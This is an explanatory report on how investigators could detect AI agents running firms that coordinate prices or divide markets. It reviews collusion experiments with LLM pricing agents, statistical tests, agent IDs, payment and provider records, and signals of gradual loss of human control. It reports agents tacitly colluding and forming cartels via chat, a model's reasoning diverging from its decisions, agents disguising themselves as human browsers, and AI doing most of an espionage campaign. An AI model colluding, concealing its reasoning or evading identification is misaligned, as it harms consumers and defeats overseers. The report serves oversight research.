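The pricing programs in the 2020 simulation by Calvano and colleagues used Q-learning, a method in which a program tries different actions and keeps a running estimate of how well each one works in each situation. The programs learned to respond to a price cut with several periods of low prices before gradually returning to high ones. Critics doubted that this would matter in practice, because the programs needed long, costly training and competitors could easily exploit them.

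Assad and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations and found that pricing software raised margins only when all local competitors adopted it, according to *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026). If the software had simply been better at predicting demand, a station that adopted it alone should have gained too. The pattern suggests that the software weakened competition, but it doesn't show how.

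Language models remove the need for long training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two GPT-4 agents sell competing products for 300 rounds. Each agent saw both prices and its own sales and profit, and could leave notes for its next turn. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention collusion. The agents could communicate only through their prices. Prices still settled above the competitive level, where neither seller could gain by changing only its own price.

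Fish and colleagues found that agents set higher prices when their instructions repeated that profit was important than when the instructions mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Agents given the profit instructions also wrote more about avoiding price wars. To check whether the writing affected the prices, the researchers rewound the simulation and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent's next price was higher by an average of about 5% of the markup a monopolist would charge.

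In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the GPT-4 experiment with a newer model, GPT-5.2, and the result held up. The average price was 1.79, about 70% of the way from the competitive price of 1.47 to the monopoly price of 1.92.

Keppo and colleagues argue that this kind of collusion is fragile. They used agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an open model, and varied how much the sellers differed from one another. They told "patient" agents to maximise profit over a long period and "impatient" ones to maximise it over a short period.

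| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two impatient agents | About 0% |
| One patient, one impatient | 10% |
| One with less data on its competitor's prices | 7% |
| One larger model, one smaller | 21% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning program that kept learning | 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

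The two teams seem to disagree about the effect of patience. When Fish and colleagues told agents that earlier profit was better than later profit, the average price hardly changed (1.685 versus 1.689). However, those instructions still asked for profit "over many periods", whereas Keppo and colleagues shortened the period. Fish and colleagues also found high prices when the two sellers had different instructions, so some differences between sellers matter much more than others.

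In these experiments, five sellers could barely keep prices high just by watching one another, so fifty sellers of the same product are unlikely to manage it. But the fifty suppliers have divided their trade into product lines, and each line may have only a few sellers. None of the experiments tested whether agents can learn to divide a market among fifty firms without communicating.

Agents that can communicate may not need to learn to coordinate from prices. In a simulated auction described in the forum post *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, models from every major developer had an optional chat channel and instructions to maximise profit. They repeatedly used the channel to form cartels and set minimum prices.

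Reading an agent's stated reasoning isn't a reliable way to detect coordination. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) tested nine language models in markets with two or three sellers. It compared each model's stated reasoning with how the model made decisions, and separately checked whether its stated intentions were honest. The most collusive model openly stated an intention to cooperate, but its reasoning was a poor guide to its decisions. The model whose reasoning best matched its decisions still charged more than the competitive price.

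### When everyone uses the same model

If competitors all use the same model, they may charge high prices without any of them responding to the others. *Collusive Pricing Under LLM* (Cao and Hu, 2026) analyses a market in which two sellers get pricing advice from one pre-trained model that has some built-in tendency to recommend high prices. Prices tend to settle at a collusive level when the model's recommendations follow that tendency closely and the developer seldom retrains it.

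When two sellers' AI agents share a tendency to charge more, the line between algorithmic monoculture and coordination blurs. Both prices rise at once, so each seller sees that charging more worked, even though it worked only because the competitor did the same. Retraining on those results could strengthen the tendency. Customers pay more, as they would under a cartel, but an investigator would find no agreement and perhaps no agent that considered what the other seller would do.

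Using the same model may also make tacit collusion easier. Keppo and colleagues suggest that Q-learning programs couldn't interpret language-model agents' attempts at cooperative pricing, which would explain why pairs of the two stayed near the competitive price. Copies of one model should have less trouble interpreting each other's pricing. So finding that all fifty suppliers use the same model would give an innocent explanation for their similar behaviour, but would also make tacit coordination somewhat more plausible.

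### Testing fifty firms at once

An investigator could start by asking whether the fifty suppliers move together more than outside events can explain. Suppose the investigator has each company's average price for 100 weeks. Many price changes have obvious causes that affect everyone, such as a rise in shipping costs or the Christmas season. For each company, the investigator estimates how strongly its prices respond to these common shocks and subtracts the effect:

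*y*ᵢₜ = *a*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ*f*ₜ + *e*ᵢₜ

Here *y*ᵢₜ is the price change of company *i* in week *t*, *a*ᵢ is the company's average price change apart from the shocks, *f*ₜ is the common shock, and *b*ᵢ is the company's sensitivity to it. With several shocks, each has its own term. The remainder, *e*ᵢₜ, is the part of the price change that the known shocks don't explain.

If the companies are independent and the investigator has accounted for every common shock, the remainders of any two companies should be uncorrelated apart from chance. The econometrician Hashem Pesaran proposed a test of this in 2004, which combines all the pairs:

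CD = √(2*T* / (*N*(*N* − 1))) × Σρᵢⱼ

*N* is the number of companies, *T* is the number of weeks, and Σρᵢⱼ is the sum of the correlations between the companies' remainders, counting each pair of companies once. CD stands for cross-sectional dependence, which means that the remainders are related across companies. If the companies are independent, the statistic has an average of about 0 and a standard deviation of about 1, so it falls below −1.96 or above 1.96 about 5% of the time.

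Suppose every pair of suppliers has a correlation of 0.05. For a single pair, *N* is 2 and the formula reduces to √*T* × ρ, which is 10 × 0.05 = 0.5. Two unrelated suppliers would produce a figure at least that far from zero more than half the time, so someone comparing the suppliers two at a time would notice nothing.

Fifty companies make 1,225 pairs, and their correlations add up to 61.25. The square root is √(200/2,450), or about 0.286, so CD is 0.286 × 61.25 = 17.5. Chance would practically never produce a value this high, because random errors in the individual correlations largely cancel out over so many pairs. The average correlation among fifty unrelated companies should be within about 0.006 of zero 95% of the time.

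The CD test adds up correlations, so positive and negative ones can cancel. If one supplier tends to expand whenever another contracts, their correlation is negative, and a group that takes turns could have a CD near zero. Squaring the correlations before adding them avoids this, but the random noise in each pair then adds up too.

How the firms are chosen also affects CD. Somebody who searches thousands of firms for the fifty that move together most closely will find a high CD even if all the firms are independent. A fair test would choose the group using the first year's data and calculate CD from the second year's.

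An investigator who doesn't know what the common shocks were can subtract the fifty companies' own average price change each week, but this removes any coordinated movement along with the shocks, because the average includes both. The subtraction also makes the remainders add up to zero each week, which forces an average correlation of about −0.02 and a CD of about −7. Subtracting the average of similar companies outside the group avoids both problems, as long as those companies aren't secretly part of it.

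### What a high score can mean

A CD of 17.5 shows that the suppliers' remainders have something in common, but not what it is. Suppose an influence the investigator left out accounts for 5% of the variation in every company's remainder, and the other 95% is unrelated across companies. Every pair then has a correlation of 0.05, as in the example.

When fifty AI-run companies behave in correlated ways, the cause could be a shock the analysis omitted, such as a port strike that delayed deliveries from the same factories. It could also be one person who owns all the companies and occasionally tells their agents to raise prices, a quirk of the AI model they all use, or messages between the agents. All four produce the same correlations, so more weeks of data would make it more certain that the companies share an influence but wouldn't show which one.

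Comparison groups can help distinguish coordination from the effects of a shared model. If fifty unrelated sellers in another country use the same model and also have an average correlation of 0.05, the suppliers' score is almost no evidence of coordination. If the unrelated sellers' average is 0.01, the shared model probably explains only part of the pattern. The comparison is fair only if both groups give the model similar instructions, since Fish and colleagues found that small changes in wording affect prices.

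### What could separate the explanations

Software updates offer a natural experiment when firms install them at different times. Suppose 25 of the fifty suppliers switch to a new model in March and the rest switch in June. If a shared model causes the similarity, the two groups' behaviour should diverge in March and converge again in June. If the cause is a common owner's instructions or messages between the firms' agents, the similarity should persist between those months, because both would still reach all fifty companies.

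Tacit coordination might also break down in March, because agents that have learned to respond to one another may not be adapted to a new model's pricing. A temporary split is therefore evidence against a common owner or an explicit agreement, but it doesn't rule out tacit coordination. The test is useful only if the new model behaves differently from the old one and the provider doesn't update every customer on the same day. An investigator would also need records from the firms or the provider to know the update dates.

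A shock that affects only one company can distinguish coordination from similar behaviour caused by a shared model or by a common shock that the analysis left out. Suppose a marketplace mistakenly suspends company nine's account for two weeks. Independent companies in other product lines have little reason to react. A coordinated group might give company nine extra credit, fill its orders and then return its customers when the account reopens. Returning the customers would be the strongest evidence of coordination, since an ordinary competitor would try to keep them.

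The shock has to be outside the group's control, and the investigator should decide which reactions count before looking at the data. One episode could easily be a coincidence, so the investigator would want several. A competition authority with the legal power to do so might create small shocks itself, for instance by having an undercover buyer offer one supplier an unusually large order for another supplier's product.

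Actions that lose a company money unless others join in also help distinguish coordination from similar behaviour. Suppose a rival that sells phone accessories starts selling phone cases in competition with company nine. Company ten doesn't sell cases, but it cuts the price of its chargers below cost, loses $1,500 in a month, and raises the price again once the rival leaves. Company ten gains little from this unless the rival threatened its own sales or another supplier will do the same for it later. A delayed shipment wouldn't explain this loss, and a shared model would explain it only if it also took such losses to help companies outside the group.

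Honest companies sometimes lose money on purpose, for example by selling one product cheaply to attract customers or accepting losses while they grow. Losses are stronger evidence of coordination if they repeatedly benefit other members of the group and the favours are later returned. A common owner would also accept a loss at one company to protect another, so investigators still need the ownership records.

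AI agents allow a further test that human cartels don't. An investigator with access to company ten's agent, its instructions and its notes could restore it to its state on the day of the price cut and run it again, much as Fish and colleagues did in their simulation. Changing only the name of the company under attack would show whether the agent helps any company in that position or only the other 49. The test would need many repetitions because the agent's answers vary from run to run, and it would work only while the provider still offered that version of the model. Monoculture could hardly explain a group that cooperates only with its own members, unless the shared instructions named those members.

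### Coordinated social-media accounts

Researchers who look for networks of fake or centrally run social-media accounts have a similar problem, because thousands of real people may share an important news story within minutes. The researchers connect accounts that do the same unusual thing at nearly the same time, such as posting an obscure link within seconds of each other or using the same hashtags in the same order. They give less weight to popular items and then look for dense clusters, much as Wachs and Kertész linked firms that bid for the same contracts.

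For firms too, rare shared behaviour is better evidence of coordination than common shared behaviour. If two firms both pay the same warehouse late, that is better evidence than if they have the same payday. But even a rare match can have an ordinary cause, as when fans of a band organise themselves to post together.

Social media accounts are easier to study than firms in some ways. They post far more often than most firms change suppliers, and the platform may be able to see that many of them log in from the same device. A platform can also ban accounts for pretending to be unconnected people, without having to prove that they broke the law. But an account gives up almost nothing by posting, so matching posts can't be evidence of coordination in the way that a company repeatedly losing money to help another can.

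## Records that show an AI agent acted

Ownership files, bank statements and price histories look much the same whether a person or an AI agent made the decision. The records that could show which it was are spread across several companies, which keep them mostly for other reasons, such as billing customers or stopping abuse.

### Following one purchase

Suppose the agent at company twelve buys 400 cables for $1,200. The owner's standing instruction is to keep popular items in stock. Software on a rented server sends that instruction, with the latest sales figures, to the company that provides the AI model. The model returns a decision to order 400 cables. The software then places the order on a warehouse's website, a payment service moves the money, and the warehouse ships the cables.

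| Party | What it can see | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Company twelve | The instruction, the agent's notes and its actions | Anything the software didn't log |
| Model provider | The text sent and returned, the time and the customer's account | Whether the cables arrived, or what other models the company uses |
| Cloud host | The renter's billing details, computing use and the addresses contacted | The contents of encrypted messages |
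| Payment service | Payer, payee, amount and time | Why the agent chose this seller |
| Warehouse | The order, the delivery address and the web connection | The instruction, and often whether a person placed the order |

Only the company and the model provider have a direct record of the decision. The provider's copy is better evidence because the company could edit its own logs, but the provider may soon delete it. In 2025, OpenAI normally kept the text that businesses sent through its API for up to 30 days to check for abuse, and approved customers could have it keep none. Banks typically have to keep payment records for at least five years. An investigator who became suspicious of the fifty suppliers after eighteen months would probably find records of every payment but little of the reasoning.

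Company twelve's logs could also provide evidence about human control. They might show that the owner cancelled an order in May and that the agent complied, which the accounts wouldn't reveal. A log full of approvals is much weaker evidence, since the owner may approve everything without reading it or have software approve it.

### Identifying the agent

When an order comes from an account in company twelve's name, the warehouse doesn't know which of the company's agents placed it. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed giving an ID to each "instance" of an AI system, which is roughly one chat session or one continuing run of an agent. The ID contains a unique string and other information, such as safety documents, past incidents, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created.

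The deployer, the organisation that runs the AI system for users, would issue the ID and attach it to the agent's requests. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which work only within one organisation's systems, from global ones, which anyone on the internet can refer to. The warehouse would need a global identifier, which the deployer could match to its own local record.

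To rely on an ID, the warehouse has to know that nobody altered it on the way, that the named deployer issued it, and that it belongs to this agent, not to another that copied it. Chan and colleagues think existing encryption, digital signatures and content-labelling standards could verify all three. The warehouse must also trust the deployer, and technology can't guarantee that the deployer is trustworthy. Even an honest deployer may attach outdated information. As of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the model's original safety document.

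The links between IDs are the most useful for finding groups. In one hypothetical case, an agent creates several sub-agents, possibly with different deployers, to make scam phone calls. The phone company records each caller's ID, and the police follow the links back to the original agent and its user. If a single agent had created the agents at all fifty suppliers, links between their IDs would reveal a connection that separate owners and bank accounts would hide.

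However, a user can break a link by copying the text of one session into a new one by hand. A user can also combine instances from two deployers in their own program, and neither deployer would detect this.

Chan and colleagues recommend limited trials in which services restrict agents that have no ID, for example by allowing them fewer requests, but they don't want sellers to shut these agents out. They also suggest that governments could require banks to ask for an ID before an AI system makes a large transaction.

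### How the A-corp's certificate works

An ID describes an agent, but the warehouse also needs to know whether the agent may spend company twelve's money. The digital certificate in *How to Count AIs* is meant to establish this. The A-corp's owner first grants the certificate to an AI manager. The manager signs the company's actions with a private key, and a national registry publishes the matching public key, which anyone can use to check a signature but not to create one.

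RSA, an old signature method, shows the principle with small numbers. The registry publishes the numbers 33 and 3, and the manager keeps the number 7 secret. To sign the message "4", the manager calculates 4⁷ = 16,384 and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. The warehouse calculates 16³ = 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the message. If somebody had changed the message to "5", the check would have failed. Real keys are hundreds of digits long, so nobody can feasibly work out the secret number from the public ones.

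The manager can also issue tokens that give other agents limited authority. If a purchasing agent's token allows orders of up to $1,000, its $1,200 cable order will fail the warehouse's check. According to the proposal, each check should take milliseconds. Each signed action also leaves a record that investigators can trace back through the tokens to the master key and the human owner. The warehouse wouldn't normally learn the owner's name.

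If the agent has no certificate, the warehouse has no contract with the A-corp to enforce. Sellers therefore have a reason to check for a certificate, at least when they deliver before the buyer pays.

A valid signature proves that somebody with the key authorised the order, but not that an AI decided to place it, because a person or a simple script could use the same key. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) makes this point about agent credentials in general and argues for a separate way to verify that an AI model took part.

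*The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) proposes nearly the opposite of an A-corp. An agent would create its own keys and hold its own money on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, without government approval or a human sponsor. Other agents and people could record its good and bad conduct, and it could pledge its reputation as security for a loan. Investigators could follow one key's activity over time, but there might be no owner to find. An agent with a bad record could presumably abandon its key and create another, losing only the reputation it had built.

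### What websites can check today

Software that visits a website usually sends a short label describing itself, but any program can send a false one. Web Bot Auth, a newer standard, replaces the label with a signature that the website checks against a registered public key. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, supports signed agents this way. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that current protocols of this kind can show that an agent had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for the agent.

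*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) surveyed 30 agents and found that only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Six agents explicitly used labels like those of the Chrome browser and home or local internet addresses, which made their visits resemble a person's. For 21 of the 30, the survey found no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI.

Agents have little incentive to disclose that they are AI. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) concludes that declaring oneself an AI remains "a liability" until agents can prove their identity. EMARKETER's *Mastercard Trends & Statistics* reports that eBay's user agreement has banned outside agents that buy autonomously for consumers since 20 February 2026. An agent that passes for a person can keep buying there until eBay catches it.

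Better standards could reduce this penalty. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) suggests that agents state their identity, their purpose and the user they represent, and prove their link to that user with a token that doesn't expose personal details. Websites could then set suitable limits for agents instead of blocking them. *AICID* (2026) describes a working prototype of a simple registry for AI systems that contribute to research, in which each record should name the underlying model and the human operator.

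### How much agents buy

Card networks are starting to identify agents' payments. Mastercard has launched Agent Pay, which recognises and authenticates agents, in the United States, completed its first such transactions in New Zealand, and run pilots in Australia, the United Arab Emirates and Latin America. According to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce* (2026), Mastercard wants shopping agents to use tokenised versions of the consumer's own card. A token is a substitute card number that the network can link to the real card without showing the shop the real number. If the network issues a separate token for the agent, the network's records can show that the agent started the payment. An agent that uses an ordinary saved card or a bank transfer leaves no such record.

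AI agents still make only a small share of purchases. Hobart-Williams (2026) reports in *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* that Visa has nearly 50 live AI partners and processed 281 billion transactions in its latest financial year, but didn't disclose how many came from agents. Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, expects agent commerce to remain "very small" relative to the company's business over the next year. Research that Mastercard cited in July 2026 estimated that agents mediate 0.4% of online purchases worldwide and 0.2% of their value, so the average agent purchase is worth about half as much as the average online purchase.

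Even that estimate may include purchases that a person approved at the end. Visa's *2026 Global Digital Shopping Index* found that 48% of online shoppers had used AI for research, but PYMNTS's *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven't* (2026) reports that McInerney said in September that consumers weren't yet letting agents control the payment. Payments between businesses are more relevant to AI-run firms. Visa expects these, particularly automatic invoice payments, to be among the first agent applications to see substantial commercial use.

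#### Counting payments on a public ledger

The x402 payment protocol seems to show far more activity. It lets software pay for data or computing with stablecoins, digital tokens that track the dollar, and records every payment on a public blockchain. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) counted 136.7 million x402 payments on the Base blockchain over 280 days ending in June 2026. The payments totaled $44.1 million, an average of about 32 cents each.

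Most of these payments weren't trade between independent parties. Ling and colleagues traced where the paying accounts got their money and where the recipients sent it. They classed 21% of the payments, making up 54% of the total value, as fictitious because an account paid itself or the money never left a closed group. Another 64% of payments stayed within a linked group that wasn't completely closed. In one such group, one funder gave 337 accounts $40 or $50 each, and the accounts made 31.6 million payments to one hub. The hub sent 98% of what it received back to the funder.

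The remaining 15% of payments went to recipients outside any group the researchers had identified. Only $187,861 demonstrably reached a service listed in the system's main catalogue. Ling and colleagues put genuine independent trade between that figure and $20.3 million. The companies that relay the payments also cover the fees, about $356,000 for all 136.7 million payments, so inflating the count costs payers almost nothing.

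This is a rare test of network detection on payments designed for AI agents. Several familiar signs of laundering didn't work, because honest agents also pay identical small amounts at regular intervals and legitimate wallet companies also fund many agents from one account. Ling and colleagues therefore relied mainly on whether the money reached an outsider. That test exposes fake trade, but the fifty suppliers would pass it because they buy real goods and pay outside carriers. The ledger doesn't show who controls an account, so even the $187,861 may include payments by people or simple scripts.

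### What model providers see across customers

A model provider can compare the accounts of many customers, which a seller can't do. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The companies could use these exchanges to train their own models. Anthropic connected some of the accounts partly through shared payment methods and coordinated timing. A provider could look for similar signs among the fifty suppliers and check whether their agents had the same unusual instructions.

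Providers can sometimes tell how much of the work a customer has delegated. In November 2025, Anthropic described an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations and estimated that Claude had done 80–90% of the work. The hackers had split the attack into tasks that each looked harmless, so Anthropic had to view them together to understand the campaign. Its September 2025 Economic Index classified 77% of the business use it sampled through its API as automation, meaning the customer mostly hands over a task instead of working on it with the model. That figure describes tasks, and a firm that automates all its invoices may still have a manager who makes every important decision.

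The misuse reports cover only cases that the providers caught, so they give no estimate of how many the providers missed. They also concern conduct that broke the providers' rules. Ordering cables and setting prices don't break those rules, so a provider that isn't looking for market division would have no reason to examine the fifty suppliers' accounts.

The group is much harder to detect if its suppliers use several providers. If 17 suppliers used one provider, 17 used another and 16 ran a model themselves, each provider could compare the 136 pairs among its own customers. Together they could examine 272 of the group's 1,225 pairs, or 22%, and neither could compare its own customers with the other's. OpenAI's October 2025 misuse report described groups that used ChatGPT alongside other companies' models, so this is plausible.

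The 16 suppliers in that example could use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Its developer would then receive none of their text. A cloud host that rented them the computers would know how much computing they bought but usually not what the model wrote. If the suppliers owned the computers, they would decide whether any record of the agents' reasoning was kept.

### Identity checks for computing customers

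Because every agent needs computing power, some researchers want cloud hosts to check their customers as banks do. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training very large AI models. The reporting requirement came from a 2023 executive order that set a provisional threshold of 10²⁶ calculations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

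That threshold is far too high to detect agents running shops. A chip that does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second would need about 69 million hours to reach it, which would cost around $140 million at $2 an hour. Each of the fifty suppliers would have to supply about $2.8 million of computing to a single training run. An agent that orders stock uses very little computing by comparison.

Checking every customer would cover smaller purchases. But fifty genuine owners would still look like fifty separate customers, as they would in a company register, particularly if they used different hosts. The 2024 proposal wouldn't have applied the identity check to companies formed in America by American owners.

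Computing records could still help once investigators suspect a group. The suppliers spend much of their surplus on rented computing, and a host could tell investigators whether the amount exceeds what fifty ordering agents would plausibly need. The host might also see whether the machines all send data to the same place.

### Privacy, secrecy and cost

Chan and colleagues warn that a long-lived agent's ID could let outsiders follow its user's purchases from site to site, as cookies do. Deployers might also keep a database connecting IDs to user accounts, which hackers could steal and governments could demand. One remedy is selective disclosure, where a seller learns that the ID is valid but only the authorities can find out whose it is. The A-corp's certificate works in much the same way. Both protect users from tracking by sellers, but not from an abusive government or a careless registry.

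Company twelve's instructions might reveal secrets that would help a rival, such as its profit margins and the highest price it will pay. To protect such secrets, a registry could record signed actions without the reasoning behind them. That seems a reasonable compromise for routine trade, but it would leave out much of the evidence that could show whether companies coordinated or acted alike because they use the same model.

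Small firms that run their own models might find IDs hard to set up, and could lose access to services or have to switch to a large deployer. Chan and colleagues suggest a free automated service like Let's Encrypt, which issues security certificates to websites. *How to Count AIs* notes that most of the technology is already in everyday use, and suggests that a lighter version of its rules could cover only high-risk areas such as finance and healthcare. That would exempt small retailers, but also the fifty suppliers.

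Detailed monitoring would also give a few companies a view of much of the economy. On Base, one company relayed 64% of x402 payments. Large model providers would be in a similar position if they issued the IDs, stored the logs and searched them for suspicious customers, some of whom might be their competitors. A public registry would move part of that power to the state, and some people would not consider that an improvement.

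### Voluntary or mandatory identification

The most serious weakness of voluntary IDs is that firms with something to hide won't use them. *FP-Agent* (2026) says schemes such as Web Bot Auth are ineffective against browsing agents that don't identify themselves. Customers may not push hard for change, because only 22% of consumers in Visa's survey looked for certified agents.

*How to Count AIs* argues that voluntary adoption would fall short. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car had no chance to check its credentials, some agents will lie, and some sellers prefer not to know who is buying. The proposal would eventually require agents that take significant actions to register, and require businesses to check them. A seller that failed to check might share liability for any harm the agent caused, and payment services could refuse unregistered agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* similarly argues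 that organisations should admit only registered agents.

Mandating IDs would make a missing ID more informative. Suppose 95% of AI-run firms that want to avoid scrutiny have no ID. If 90% of honest ones also have none, the likelihood ratio of a missing ID is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, so its absence is almost no evidence. If a mandate cut the honest firms' share to 2% and the 95% didn't change, the ratio would be 47.5.

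But the others would change, because they would now lose their suppliers and bank accounts if they refused to register. If only 10% of them still had no ID, the ratio would fall to 5, and the other 90% would have valid credentials. The fifty suppliers would probably be in that 90%, since each has a real owner and a lawful business to protect. The registry would then show that agents run them. To learn whether the agents coordinate, investigators would need links between the IDs or messages between the companies, and there would be none if the agents had only learned to respond to one another's prices.

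## Economy-wide signals and what each can show

National statistics might reveal gradual disempowerment even if every firm passed inspection. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring it by estimating AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and the amount AI systems spend without supervision.

These economy-wide measures lack an external reference point, because nobody can calibrate them on an economy known to have slipped out of human control. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that the concept of gradual disempowerment itself still needs a formal framework that clearly defines it, even for military systems alone.

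### The proposed measures

National accounts have no line for an AI share of GDP comparable to the labour share. They divide income mainly between workers and owners, and an AI system's earnings go to whoever owns it. Suppose one of the fifty suppliers sells $1 million of goods in a year. It spends $600,000 on stock and other inputs, $20,000 on AI services and $80,000 on wages, which leaves $300,000 in profit. After stock and other inputs, $400,000 remains to be divided. AI's share of that is 5% if it counts only what the company pays for AI services, and 80% if it counts everything that didn't go to workers. The 5% figure could shrink while agents do more of the work, because AI services may get cheaper.

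Statisticians can't yet measure even total spending on AI services across the economy. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) explains that AI is counted within broader categories such as software and IT equipment, and that the largest companies don't report their AI revenue separately. The closest available figure is for all investment in information-processing equipment and software, which was about 4% of American GDP in 2025.

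The fraction of corporate decisions that AI makes has no workable definition. If an agent recommends buying a warehouse and the directors approve after reading its one-page summary, it is unclear who made the decision. A survey could measure something narrower, such as the share of orders above $100,000 that went out without a person's approval. *The Agentic Economy* (Gondauri and Batiashvili, 2026) notes that comparable worldwide data on delegated AI tasks and human override don't exist.

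Unsupervised spending is the easiest of the three to measure, since card networks are starting to mark agents' payments, but "unsupervised" still needs a definition. An owner who gives an agent $5,000 a month to spend supervises the total but none of the individual purchases. Existing estimates of how much agents buy don't distinguish between these two levels of supervision.

For now, anyone looking for gradual disempowerment has to rely on statistics designed for other purposes.

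### Three changes that look alike

Suppose a retailer replaces 100 employees with AI agents. This is displacement, meaning that AI does work people used to be paid to do. If one family owns the retailer and keeps the money it used to spend on wages, income has also become concentrated among human owners. People have lost control only if the family can't find out what the agents are doing, change it or stop it. The labour share falls by the same amount whether or not the family is in control.

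The likelihood ratios in the table compare two possible economies that both use AI widely, one in which a substantial part of business is outside effective human control and one in which human owners are still in charge. Comparing the first with an economy without AI would give much higher ratios for some signals, but these would mostly reflect the spread of AI.

The ratios are rough judgements. For instance, a long fall in the labour share seems about 90% likely if people have lost control and 75% likely if they haven't, which gives a ratio of 1.2. If the chance that people have lost control was first put at 1%, seeing such a fall would raise it to only about 1.2%.

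| Signal | What loss of control would predict | Strongest ordinary explanation | Rough likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour share | A long fall | Pay lags behind output, as it did before AI agents | 1.2 |
| Household consumption share | A long fall | An investment boom | 2 |
| Revenue per employee | A rise | Better tools, or outsourcing | 1.1 |
| Firms without employees | More of them, with larger sales | Self-employment | 1.1 |
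| Business formation | Bursts of new firms | Side businesses and cheap registration | 1.2 |
| Trade among AI-run firms | Growth, with little reaching human buyers | Longer supply chains | 3 |
| Retained profits | Profits that no person ever receives | Owners reinvest to grow | 1.2 |
| Computing and electricity | Rising use that serves no person | More paying customers | 1.1 |

### The labour share

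The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put the labour share of American nonfarm business output at 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports a newer Commerce Department figure, which measures workers' pay and benefits as a share of the whole economy's income. By that measure, 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

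Neither figure is directly comparable with the 60% that Kulveit and colleagues cite, which comes from an international dataset with its own definitions. Much of the apparent drop from 60% to 49.6% would come from the difference in definitions.

The decline is still real, but AI agents did not start it. The Federal Reserve's Michael Barr said in a November 2026 speech that labour's share of national income stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). Agents that could run a shop came more than twenty years later. Economists have suggested globalisation, weaker unions and the market power of large companies as causes.

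Short-term changes in the labour share should be interpreted cautiously because the bureau revises its figures. Indeed's Hiring Lab gave the labour share for the first quarter of 2026 as 54.1%, while Quartz (2026) reported 53.7% for the same quarter after a revision. That 0.4-point difference is nearly half the size of the next quarter's drop, from 53.7% to 52.8%.

A slow year for wages is enough to bring the labour share to a record low. In the year to the second quarter, output per hour rose 2.2% while hourly pay, adjusted for consumer prices, fell 0.1%. If businesses' own prices rose at the same rate as consumer prices, the labour share fell to 0.999/1.022 of its level a year earlier, a drop of about 1.2 points from a starting share of 54%. AI may have contributed by weakening workers' bargaining power, but we can't tell from this calculation whether it did.

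A steady labour share wouldn't prove that people are in control either. Luna, the agent that runs the Andon Market shop, hires human employees, and a company whose agents direct a thousand workers would have an ordinary wage bill. Pay could even rise for a while. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues include, wages grow while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before automation is complete.

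### Household consumption

Consumer spending makes up 70% of American GDP, which Kulveit and colleagues see as a sign that human wants drive most demand. Consumers also remain important to growth. Carpinelli and colleagues calculate that household spending contributed 1.7 percentage points of the 3.8% annualised growth in the second quarter of 2025, while technology investment contributed 0.6 points after subtracting imports.

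In an economy with no government or foreign trade, GDP is consumption plus investment. If households consume 70 and investment is 20, GDP is 90 and the consumption share is 78%. If investment later rises to 60 while households still consume 70, GDP rises to 130 and the consumption share falls to 54%, although nobody consumes less.

This could happen because AI-run firms are expanding for their own ends. They build data centres to serve other AI-run firms, which use their earnings to build more data centres. People still get their 70, but they don't benefit from the extra production. They also have less influence as buyers. If households cut their spending by a tenth, GDP initially falls by 7, which is 7.8% of the old economy but only 5.4% of the new one.

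An ordinary investment boom would produce the same numbers. Investors might expect demand for computing to grow and build data centres in advance, as earlier investors did with railways. Households would consume more once the new capacity was in use.

Data on who saves can't show whether shareholders agreed to let firms retain earnings. This economy produces 130 and consumes 70, so total saving must be 60. Suppose households receive 80 in wages and dividends and save 10, so that firms retain the other 50. The accounts would show the same 50 whether shareholders voted for this because they expect larger dividends later or asked for the money and failed to get it.

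The explanations should become easier to tell apart over time. If investment stays at 60 for ten years and consumption never rises, it becomes less plausible that firms are building for future customers. But data centres complicate this test because their equipment quickly wears out or becomes obsolete. Carpinelli and colleagues expect a permanent rise in demand for computing to require sustained, rapid replacement. If servers last five years, maintaining a stock worth 200 costs 40 a year, which would account for the whole increase in investment. Economists would therefore need to subtract depreciation from investment.

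Even a low consumption share that lasts for decades can result from human decisions. Household consumption in China has been around 40% of GDP or less for most of the past twenty years, largely because of government policy and high saving.

The consumption share can also stay high when people lose influence. Governments could tax AI companies and give everyone a generous income to spend. AI agents might choose what households buy, but the accounts would still record the spending as household consumption. A long fall in this share is better evidence than a fall in the labour share, but a ratio of 2 is still weak evidence.

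### Purchases that cancel out

In the small economy, AI-run firms affected GDP by buying data centres. If they had bought each other's services instead, GDP might not have changed.

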